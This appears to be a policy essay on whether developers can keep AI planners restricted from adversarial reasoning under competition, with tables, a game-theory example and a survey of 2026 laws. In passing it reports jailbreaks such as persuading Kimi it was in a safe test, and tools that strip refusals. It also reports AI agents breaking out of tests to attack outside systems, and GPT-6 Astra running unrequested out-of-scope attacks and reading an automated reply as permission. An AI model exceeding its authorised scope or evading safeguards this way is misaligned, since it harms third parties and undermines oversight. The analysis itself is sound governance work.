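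The known uses also vary. NPR found people making pornography, a pro-ISIS chat room user who claimed to have researched explosives, and a criminal forum post recommending Heretic for planning scam calls. It also mentioned security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Some of these users may have left a hosted model after a refusal, but others would never have been customers for a commercial planner.

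The count does show that an unrestricted rival is easy to obtain, which is the third step of the displacement argument. Customers don't need the skill to remove a model's refusals, because other people have already uploaded models with the refusals removed. But abliteration only exposes abilities that a model already has, so it would probably have little effect on a planner trained without knowledge of attacks.

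### What a customer gives up by leaving

Buyers who move to an open-weight model usually get a less capable one. NPR cites the *International AI Safety Report*, which puts open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. The security technologist Bruce Schneier thinks the gap is smaller. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), he argues that the American companies' lead is now only a few months, so attempts to limit access to their models will fail.

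For some security tasks, the gap may already be negligible. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws in two evaluations by the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep. GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. By August its successor, GLM-5.3, had scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), this was higher than the scores of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but both models remained ahead on ExploitBench, which tests exploiting flaws.

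The gap is wider outside security. SecureWorld's *Alert* says that GLM-5.2 still trailed the best American models on general reasoning, and that nobody had independently verified some of Z.ai's claims of parity. In September Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, scored Fable 5.1 at 53 on its general index. SiliconANGLE reported a comparison from the same month in which the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 44.

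A firm that moves all its work to an open-weight model would therefore lose little capability when looking for flaws but more when writing software or reports. This favours splitting work between restricted and open-weight models, as both Hugging Face and Crowdfense seem to have done. A restricted planner with a large general lead could also lose many customers' security work but keep their other work.

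Better supporting software can narrow the gap further. Schneier points to the Czech company Aisle, which reproduced some of Mythos's discoveries using a smaller, cheaper model in a more sophisticated harness, the software that gives a model its tools and divides up its work. Reproducing a discovery is generally easier than making it first, because the researcher knows there is something to find. SRLabs had a small open-weight model review a finance app and a voting app on a Mac laptop, without sending source code elsewhere. The model produced about as many findings as far larger cloud models did, including some they had missed, but the count doesn't show how many findings were correct or important. SRLabs concluded that local models work best alongside cloud ones.

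Lawfare similarly judged that earlier open-weight models could not conduct fully automated attack campaigns on request but could already speed up an expert's work. Experts can supply the judgement that a weaker model lacks, so they lose less than novices would by switching to one. They are also the customers with the most adversarial work.

Open-weight developers may also start restricting their models. When Axios reported on GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai was limiting access to selected security partners in controlled environments. If developers generally become more cautious as their models get better at attacks, buyers who leave one restricted system may find restrictions on the next. They can still keep any open-weight model they have already downloaded.

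### Fable's safeguards from June to September

Developers can also abandon a restriction before many customers leave. Anthropic changed the safeguards on Fable several times in its first three months, loosening them in some cases and tightening them in others.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with wide safety margins | Filters catch some harmless security requests and almost all biology |
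| 10 June | Anthropic gives up hidden limits on AI research | Customers can see when the safeguard intervenes |
| 1 July | Return to sale with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | More false positives in routine coding and debugging |
| 7 August | New biology classifier | About 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 with new cybersecurity rules | About 60 percent fewer security interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool |

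Anthropic's quickest reversal concerned its safeguard against helping rival AI developers, which it expected to affect only about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The original policy said that users would not be told (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic backed down the day after launch.

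Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible, so the successful objection was to its secrecy. If a safeguard weakens answers without notice, customers have to wonder whether a bad answer was deliberate. A restricted planner could raise the same suspicion, because even a developer that disclosed the restriction might be unable to tell customers which plans it had affected.

Government pressure led to the July change, which made Fable less useful. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Their report prompted the US government to impose export restrictions, and Anthropic withdrew the model from sale. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless requests.

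In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The stricter classifier therefore withheld something customers could easily get elsewhere, which should encourage them to leave while doing little to reduce total risk. Anthropic accepted these drawbacks, but it wanted to put the model back on sale, so it was hardly taking a commercial loss for safety alone.

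### Better filters or a lower standard

The later changes made Fable more useful. Whether they weakened protection depends on which requests the filters stopped blocking. A filter that blocks fewer harmless requests and catches dangerous ones as often as before lowers the alignment tax without reducing safety. The tax also falls if the developer lowers its safety standard and permits work it used to consider too risky.

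The biology change seems mostly to have made the classifier more accurate. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what it should catch, consulted experts, retrained it, and then checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research. The questions it stopped blocking were mostly everyday ones about topics such as symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic says it started with a very broad filter because waiting for a precise one would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. By that account, the company accepted a large initial loss of capability in order to launch early, and competition may have influenced that decision.

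The September change improved accuracy and also allowed more tasks. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, but still sends penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs to weaker models. The announcement describes the effect as 60 percent fewer false positives in one place and about 60 percent fewer interventions per session in another. These measures differ because if Anthropic deliberately blocked a task in August and allowed it in September, interventions would fall, but the August block may not have been a false positive.

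The 60 percent cut in interventions is measured against Fable 5's previous safeguards, presumably those in force since July, when false positives had gone up. If the July classifier had raised interventions from 100 to 125, for example, a 60 percent cut would bring them down to 50, which is half of the launch level rather than two-fifths. Anthropic hasn't said how much of the reduction came from undoing July's increase, from the new permission or from better recognition. It does report in its system card that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, so the September change did more than reverse the one in July.

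Anthropic did lower its standard for vulnerability searches when it allowed them on a more capable model. The decision can still be defended on safety grounds, because a defender can repair a flaw as soon as somebody finds it, while an attacker also has to build an exploit, and Fable 5.1 is still meant to refuse that step. Anthropic reports that external testers found no critical way around the new safeguards. Those tests measure how hard it is to get forbidden help from the model, not whether the newly permitted help is safe.

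By August, open-weight models were competitive at finding flaws but still behind at exploiting them. Anthropic relaxed its restriction on finding flaws and kept the one on exploiting them. A company worried about losing customers might do exactly that, because customers can leave most easily where rivals are strong. So might a company that cared only about safety, because withholding an ability that attackers can download prevents little harm. The change alone doesn't show which motive mattered more.

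Anthropic was certainly trying to please customers. It presented the new safeguards, a price cut and stronger data privacy together as answers to their feedback, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* concludes that it was doing a lot to retain them. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of the interventions. His users had already chosen a service that makes switching easy, and he profits when customers use several models, so they may not represent Anthropic's customers in general.

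Anthropic changed the price, the privacy terms and the filters at the same time, so a rise in sales after 1 September would not show which change customers cared about. Anthropic could learn more by comparing security firms' use of Fable with other customers' use before and after that date. Both groups received the price cut and the privacy changes, but only the security firms had much to gain from the looser cybersecurity filter. If their use rose noticeably more, the stricter filter had probably been driving work away. Anthropic does not appear to have published such a comparison.

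### Trusted access

A developer can also try to keep affected customers by verifying who they are and then giving them a less restricted version. Anthropic does this for security workers through its Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI through Trusted Access for Cyber. According to Antipov, approved users get fewer refusals, but clearly malicious work is still banned. OpenAI permits tasks such as finding flaws, analysing malware, reverse-engineering programs and checking fixes, but requires further approval for riskier work, such as developing exploits under controlled conditions.

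Vetting customers helps when a defender's request looks just like an attacker's, because checking a customer's identity and employer gives the developer evidence that isn't in the request. According to teiss, attackers in several recent breaches convinced models that their requests were for legitimate defensive work.

Vetting reduces the capability buyers lose on work affected by restrictions, but it adds some administration. WWT, a technology services company, says that some applicants report approval within one business day, and it advises companies to apply before they have an incident. A one-day wait matters little for a planned penetration test, but Hugging Face needed its analysis in hours. MindStudio, a software company, says that OpenAI has since given Hugging Face trusted access.

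The schemes also leave many people out. In September Anthropic still offered vetted security workers only versions of Opus and Sonnet with lighter safeguards, though it said Mythos-class models would follow. It limited Mythos 5.1 to certain American organisations while it discussed wider access with the US government. Independent researchers and foreign companies that do security research may struggle to qualify, but they can download GLM without approval. Trusted access is therefore likely to retain large American customers better than small or foreign ones.

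Anthropic sells another kind of access through Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs for a person to review. The customer benefits from adversarial reasoning but cannot direct it at someone else's system. This resembles the specialist services that Drexler's picture suggests, except that the same company supplies both the restricted product and the specialist one. If it works well, a customer can split its work between the two without leaving Anthropic.

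A developer of restricted planners could copy either arrangement, but it would need a second, unrestricted planner. That might be acceptable if the main fear is misuse by customers, because vetting reduces the number of people who can direct the dangerous system. Vetting does much less if the fear is that the planner will get around its safeguards. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test that OpenAI was running, so vetting customers would not have prevented it.

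### Pledges, pauses and a withheld release

Competition can change what developers promise as well as what they sell. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the danger. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely matches the fourth step of the displacement argument, in which a developer gives up a restriction because it expects to fall behind. It also fits the race models in which a developer with a large lead can be more cautious.

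Yet four months later Anthropic launched Fable with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied to a model. The two decisions are easier to reconcile given that a pause delays the whole product, while Fable's filters affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions. A developer may reject a pause and still accept filters. Its willingness to restrict a planner would then depend on whether it saw the restriction as a limit on a few tasks or as a handicap in the race to build better AI.

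Later in the year, developers did accept delays. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In September, after another agent got around the controls on its Internet access, the company announced a broader pause in work with its most capable models. TechSpot reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped external cybersecurity tests after some of its models acted against real systems, and added more containment and monitoring before resuming.

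These pauses show that competition doesn't always prevent developers from slowing down, but every pause followed an incident. The Hugging Face attack harmed an outside company and could be traced to OpenAI, which risked lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers if it happened again. In Tan's model, developers show restraint when they bear much of the loss themselves. Restricting a planner is a harder choice for a developer, because it would have to give up capability before anything went wrong, and partly to prevent harm to strangers.

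It is hard to measure how much the pauses hurt OpenAI. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two days before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. The investor Gavin Baker called the timing "quite a flex" on Anthropic's part. OpenAI may have lost some prestige and sales, but there are no public figures for either, and Astra might have been late for other reasons.

Reuters, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, said in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Most buyers would not want a planner that does things they haven't authorised, so releasing it could also have lost OpenAI customers. The decision is good evidence that a developer will delay a model it considers unreliable, but weaker evidence that a developer would restrict a planner that works as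 customers wish.

Anthropic's revenue offers a rough check on the idea that strict safeguards drive customers away. In August Reuters reported, citing a source, that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, when Fable's filters were at their strictest. But Fable had been on sale for only about five weeks by then, and the figure covers all of Anthropic's products. Revenue had been growing very quickly before Fable existed, and it might have grown faster with looser filters. If security work brings in only a small part of the total, most security customers could move that work to GLM without visibly affecting Anthropic's revenue.

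## Whether law can impose the cost on everyone

Hugging Face could move its log analysis to GLM-5.2 because no law stopped Z.ai from offering what the hosted services had blocked. If every developer had to apply the same restriction, customers would have no better product to move to, and developers would not lose sales by restricting. Supporters of restricted planners can therefore answer the third step of the displacement argument by using the law to remove the less restricted rival.

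### Why a common rule might work

Pollution rules are the usual comparison. A factory that pays to clean its smoke while its competitors don't has higher costs and may lose customers. If the law requires all of them to clean their smoke, the cost remains, and buyers probably pay part of it in higher prices, but no factory gains an advantage over its competitors by polluting.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can create a collective action problem, in which each company does better by spending less on safety even though all of them would prefer that nobody did. Regulation can solve the problem by removing that option or making it more expensive.

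An example with invented numbers shows how. Two developers sell planners, and the table gives the yearly profit of one of them.

| This developer's choice | Rival restricts | Rival doesn't restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 50 | 20 |
| Don't restrict | 60 | 40 |
| Don't restrict and pay a fine of 15 | 45 | 25 |

Without a fine, a developer earns more by dropping the restriction whatever its rival does, so both drop it and earn 40 each instead of the 50 they would earn if both kept it. With a fine of 15, a developer should restrict if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. With a fine above 20, restricting is the better choice whatever the rival does. These figures assume that the regulator catches every offender. If it catches only half, the fines must be twice as large.

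Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from being first, don't all race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. This is a reasonable reading of history, but the paper doesn't test it.

The parallel with pollution is weaker for a broad restriction. Banning adversarial reasoning in every planner would weaken the defences of the security firm's clients, whereas cleaning a factory's smoke doesn't make its neighbours less able to protect themselves. A common rule also wouldn't reduce the capability that buyers lose. A narrow restriction would take almost no capability from buyers, so it would be much easier to defend as a law.

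### When buyers would still leave

A law that restricts planners may still leave customers an unlawful or unregulated alternative. Suppose every lawful seller restricts its planner, so the security firm can get an unrestricted one only by using an open-weight model or buying from a seller that evades the rule. Let *g* be the fraction by which this alternative is worth less to the firm than a lawful unrestricted planner would be. By the earlier formula, the restricted planner is worth 62 a year to the firm. The alternative is worth 100(1 − *g*), so the firm still switches if *g* is below 0.38.

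Open-weight models probably meet that condition. On the general index from Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 was about 17 percent behind Fable 5.1. The gap is wider for exploiting flaws than for finding them, and a 17 percent lower score doesn't necessarily mean a 17 percent loss of value. Still, the firm would prefer the restricted planner only if the lag were more than twice as large as the gap on the index.

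The condition also leaves out the possibility that the firm splits its work, using the alternative only for the adversarial part. The firm then gets 100(1 − *fg*) + (1 − *f*)*t* − *k*, or 96.2 − 70*g* with the earlier numbers.

| *g* | Restricted planner only | Alternative only | Split | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 62 | **90** | 89.2 | Leave |
| 0.17 | 62 | 83 | **84.3** | Split |
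| 0.40 | 62 | 60 | **68.2** | Split |
| 0.50 | **62** | 50 | 61.2 | Stay |

Splitting raises the limit on *g* from 0.38 to about 0.49. The online platform would split as long as *g* was below 0.25, and the general office would stay with the restricted planner at any *g*.

A law could also punish buyers for using an unrestricted planner. At *g* = 0.17 the security firm gains 22.3 a year by splitting, so the expected penalty would have to exceed that. If inspectors caught one offender in twenty each year, the fine would have to be about 446, more than four times the yearly value of all the firm's planning. A smaller fine might deter a company that has insurers and wants to protect its reputation, but it would hardly deter a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a private machine. A broad rule could therefore weaken defenders more than attackers.

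### Defining and checking the restriction

Regulators and companies need to agree on what counts as a violation. Askell and colleagues point out that a vague agreement may leave no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, in which case companies can't tell when a rival has cheated.

A law against adversarial reasoning could define the offence by what a planner produces, what it can do or how it searches. A ban on producing attack code is the easiest to write, but a developer could satisfy it by putting an output filter around an unrestricted model. A limit on ability could set a maximum score on a test such as ExploitBench, though a developer might train a planner to do badly on the test. A limit on search is closest to the original proposal, but it would have to distinguish planning a break-in from playing chess or looking for fraud, and also cover a user who describes an intrusion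 as a delivery route.

How well an inspector could check such a limit depends on the planner's design. If engineers wrote the list of actions by hand, the inspector can read it. If the developer left knowledge of attacks out of the training data, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did for biological weapons, the inspector can examine the data. If the model was trained on most of the Internet, the inspector can do little except test it, and failing to make it plan an attack doesn't prove that it can't.

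The difficulty of monitoring matters for agreements between companies or countries as well as for law. Askell and colleagues note that some participants in debates about autonomous weapons have cited it as a reason to reject strict rules. They also warn that AI companies can relocate easily, so a strict national law might lead countries to compete for them with lighter rules.

### The law in December 2026

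The main laws on advanced AI in Europe and the United States mostly require developers to assess risks, publish what they do about them and report accidents. None of these laws appears to limit how a planner reasons.

| Law, bill or agreement | Whom it binds | Main requirements | Limit on a planner's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful | Documentation; for the most powerful, testing, risk reduction and incident reports | None |
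| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety plan, risk reports, incident reports, yearly outside audit | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Safety plan, transparency reports, incident reports | None |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Developers who choose to seek certification | Review by a private body | None |
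| California AB 1405, as introduced | AI auditors | Enrolment with the state and standards of conduct | None |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls, outside evaluation, board oversight | None, but models should not hack in unintended ways |

The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models, meaning that somebody has to try to make them misbehave. Such tests need adversarial reasoning, so banning that reasoning in every planner would deprive testers of a tool they could use to comply with the Act.

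Illinois has the most detailed American law. An earlier version, the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines catastrophic risk partly as the danger that a model evades its developer's or user's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must explain how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight when they use it internally. If a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, the developer must report it within 72 hours, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Legislators were thus worried about the behaviour that a narrow restriction is meant to prevent, but they let developers choose how to prevent it.

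The Illinois rules could still make a voluntary restriction more durable. A large developer must follow its own published safety plan and must not make materially false statements about complying with it. If a developer promised in its plan that its planner would never search for ways around its monitor, the law would bind it to that promise, and an independent auditor would check whether it had complied. The developer could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. These rules would give each of the two developers in the example better reason to believe that the other was restricting its planner.

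Illinois's frontier AI safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its rules on safety plans and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the only AI law in the United States that requires outside audits. A draft federal bill would license organisations to do similar work, and Virginia has told its officials to study the idea.

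New York's law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists greater transparency as its purpose. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped the outside audits in earlier drafts. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that a new state office will be able to make further rules. That office could ask developers for more detail about their restrictions, though limiting reasoning would go well beyond requiring transparency.

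California already has a similar transparency law, and Illinois modelled its own on it. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would give certified AI developers some protection from lawsuits, and AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors. Either bill could help a regulator check that developers comply with a restriction, but the restriction itself would have to come from another law.

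The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California, New York and Illinois laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any developer, including foreign ones, whose models are accessible to users in those states. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027. A small model that finds flaws well enough to be useful to an expert might not be covered, and a classical planner would not be, because it isn't a foundation model. State attorneys general are largely responsible for enforcement. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York laws bar private lawsuits under them.

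### Bills in Congress

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law on 1 December, when panelists debated one (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require audits and incident reports from developers above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. The bill would then set a common minimum, which is enough for a uniform restriction.

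Another proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, comes closer to the subject of adversarial reasoning. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would bar the release of superintelligent systems, which it defines partly by their ability to get into secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a person tries to shut them down. A planner without these abilities would be less likely to count as superintelligent, so the bill might give developers a reason to leave them out.

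However, the criterion about secured systems would create the same difficulty as a broad restriction. A planner that performs penetration tests with the owner's permission could usually do the same without it. Whether the bill affected such planners would depend on how many of its criteria a system had to meet.

Other bills would make developers pay for harm instead of restricting their products. Crowell & Moring lists two that would allow lawsuits against the developers and operators of AI agents that hack into systems. In Tan's model, a penalty that falls only on whoever causes the disaster makes rushing less attractive, and these bills would have a similar effect. They would also not need to define adversarial reasoning, because a court would look at the damage. But a developer may be unable to pay for a very large disaster that its model contributed to, and victims may be unable to trace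 an attack to a particular model.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing.

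The companies promised to monitor their models, check their own controls, bring in an outside evaluator and have an independent board committee oversee the process. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms partly as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the companies are also expected to ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. An unrestricted planner that attacks only the targets its user names would comply. The accord sets no common test or auditor, so two companies could restrict their planners by very different amounts and both claim to be keeping it.

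Industries have policed themselves before, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme in the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One possible reason is its agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful sanctions. The White House accord has no such regulator, but its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law.

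### A restriction on one developer

The US government's restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 burdened a single developer, whereas a common rule would burden all of them. On 12 June, three days after the models' release, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. It restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations after the government gave approval on 26 June, and restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

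For those 19 days, Fable's customers lost all of its value, including for work unrelated to security. Rival models that could find the same flaws stayed on sale, so the restriction put one developer at the largest possible disadvantage without removing the ability that had caused concern. The episode shows how a badly designed rule could push customers to other models, but nobody appears to have published figures on how many switched.

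The way the restriction ended would also worry a developer deciding whether to rely on the law. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's executives negotiated with the Commerce Secretary and other officials, who promised to lift the controls once the government's security concerns were addressed. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that government approval of advanced models had no set process. Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* quoted a similar complaint about "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" from Christopher Padilla, a former official in charge of export controls.

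Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies to draft a standard for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The June jailbreak would presumably score low on the first measure, because weaker models gave the same help. A standard like this would give regulators a more consistent basis for acting and would compare a model with its rivals instead of assessing it alone.

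Anthropic also called for regulation "applied equally across frontier model developers". A company that already has strict safeguards would benefit if its competitors had to adopt them too, but a common rule is meant to have that effect. A rule limited to frontier developers would leave out smaller open-weight models that can do some of the same work.

### The dispute over open-weight models

A restriction on everyone is hard to maintain if buyers can download a model and remove its safeguards. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible and let more people find and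 repair flaws. They also argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

The Hugging Face break-in supports this last point. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) observes that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American services that had refused its log. He accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden weaknesses, but wants policymakers to judge security benefits and risks case by case instead of by country of origin. The incident supports keeping models completely unrestricted less strongly, because a more accurate filter or faster trusted access might have met the same need.

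Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed with the letter a few days later. He thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them.

Users may not need to alter the weights. The AI security company Mindgard persuaded Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, that it was running in a safe test environment. According to Mindgard, the model then gave dangerous information about weapons and attacks, and wrote instructions for an assistant with even fewer limits. The process took a week. Users can jailbreak closed models too, but the developers of those models can see misuse and change the safeguards for every customer at once, whereas Moonshot can't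 update a copy on somebody else's computer.

Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open ones. The two sides also focus on different harms. The letter's argument is strongest for ordinary defenders, who would lose a useful tool if open models disappeared, while Amodei's is strongest if one unrestricted system could do enormous damage, because no country could recall copies of it.

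A law could also regulate how developers make open-weight models without banning them. Requiring models to refuse certain requests would achieve little, since users can remove the refusals. Requiring developers to leave knowledge of attacks out of the training data might last longer, judging by O'Brien and colleagues' results with biology. But that would make the models much less useful to defenders, who use GLM because it understands attacks, and it wouldn't affect models people have already downloaded. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act, mentioned by Crowell & Moring, would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. That might cover tools like Heretic, but it would be difficult to enforce against free software that people copy privately.

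### Rules across borders

Moonshot and Z.ai are Chinese, so a common rule would probably need China's cooperation to be effective. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI. These could build some of the trust that Askell and colleagues consider necessary for cooperation, but neither requires developers in either country to restrict their planners.

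The United States can also act alone by limiting China's access to chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. In November the department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, and members of Congress were trying to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill.

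If these controls slowed Chinese developers, they would raise *g* and make leaving a restricted planner less attractive. They would do this by making Chinese open-weight models worse at everything, including harmless tasks such as scheduling deliveries and repairing software. If 17 percent is a fair estimate of the present gap, the gap would have to nearly triple before the security firm in the example stopped splitting its work.

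## Whether buyers prefer restricted systems because they trust them

Restricted planners would not need legal support if buyers preferred them, and some buyers might. A bank that lets a planner run its computer network has to answer to customers and regulators for whatever the planner does. A planner that never looks for ways around its instructions gives the bank less to answer for, so the bank might choose it even though it does some work less well.

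Some writers on AI safety call a safety measure that also raises a company's profits an alignment windfall, in contrast with an alignment tax. A common example is training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which made them less offensive and much easier to sell. Restricting a planner would be a windfall if enough buyers valued being able to trust it more than what they lost to the restriction, and if they could tell whether a planner was restricted.

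### Agents that went out of bounds

Several incidents in 2026 gave buyers reason to worry about what a planner might do. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Claude models entered the systems of three organisations without permission during Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, after a setup mistake left a test environment connected to the Internet. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files.

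Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes these cases alongside results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the OpenAI classifiers meant to block such attacks. Astra often asked for permission first. When an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes took that as approval.

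The newer models may be no less obedient than the older ones, since a model that can't complete such an attack scores zero however willing it is. Astra is a much better attacker than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Sol failed every time on a hardened simulated network that Astra always solved. The cause hardly matters to a buyer, because a more capable planner can do more damage when it exceeds its instructions. How often Astra would do so for a customer with the filters switched on is unknown, and AISI warned that the models might have behaved differently because they detected signs of a simulation.

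These incidents give buyers more reason to want some restrictions than others. A security firm wants a planner that attacks only the systems on its client's list. A broad restriction would prevent attacks on other systems, but only by making the planner useless for the job. A narrow restriction that covered just the planner's off switch and monitor might not prevent them, because attacking a stranger's software may not involve either. The firm would pay most for a restriction that also covered the limits its client had set.

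### What people say they want

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which researches and polls opinion on AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in the United States. Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. A narrow restriction is meant to protect that kind of safeguard. But respondents didn't have to give up anything to say they wanted an off switch, and few people would say they didn't want one.

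*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people compared packages of rules that differed in several ways at once, so they usually had to give up something they wanted. Participants generally put safety before innovation, but they were choosing as citizens among rules that would apply to everyone. A voter who wants every planner restricted can still sensibly buy an unrestricted one while rivals are free to do the same.

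*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) comes closer to measuring purchases, because it examines what people would pay for AI agents. Each one-unit increase in trust in AI was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of being willing to pay anything, whether as a one-time or monthly payment. Among those willing to pay, trust did not predict how much they would pay. If the same holds for restricted planners, a trusted developer might win more customers without being able to charge each of them more. But the survey measured trust in AI generally, and people who are enthusiastic about AI may both trust it and pay for it without caring how a developer restricts it.

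In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) reports a choice experiment with 1,999 American users of AI assistants, conducted for the company Profound. Each participant made six choices between two invented subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied in price and in how the provider handled conversations. Removing human review made people about 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan, and each extra dollar a month made them about one point less likely. Zou therefore estimated that participants valued the absence of human review at $11.20 a month, compared with $6.46 for avoiding sponsored answers and $2.97 for keeping conversations out of the model's training.

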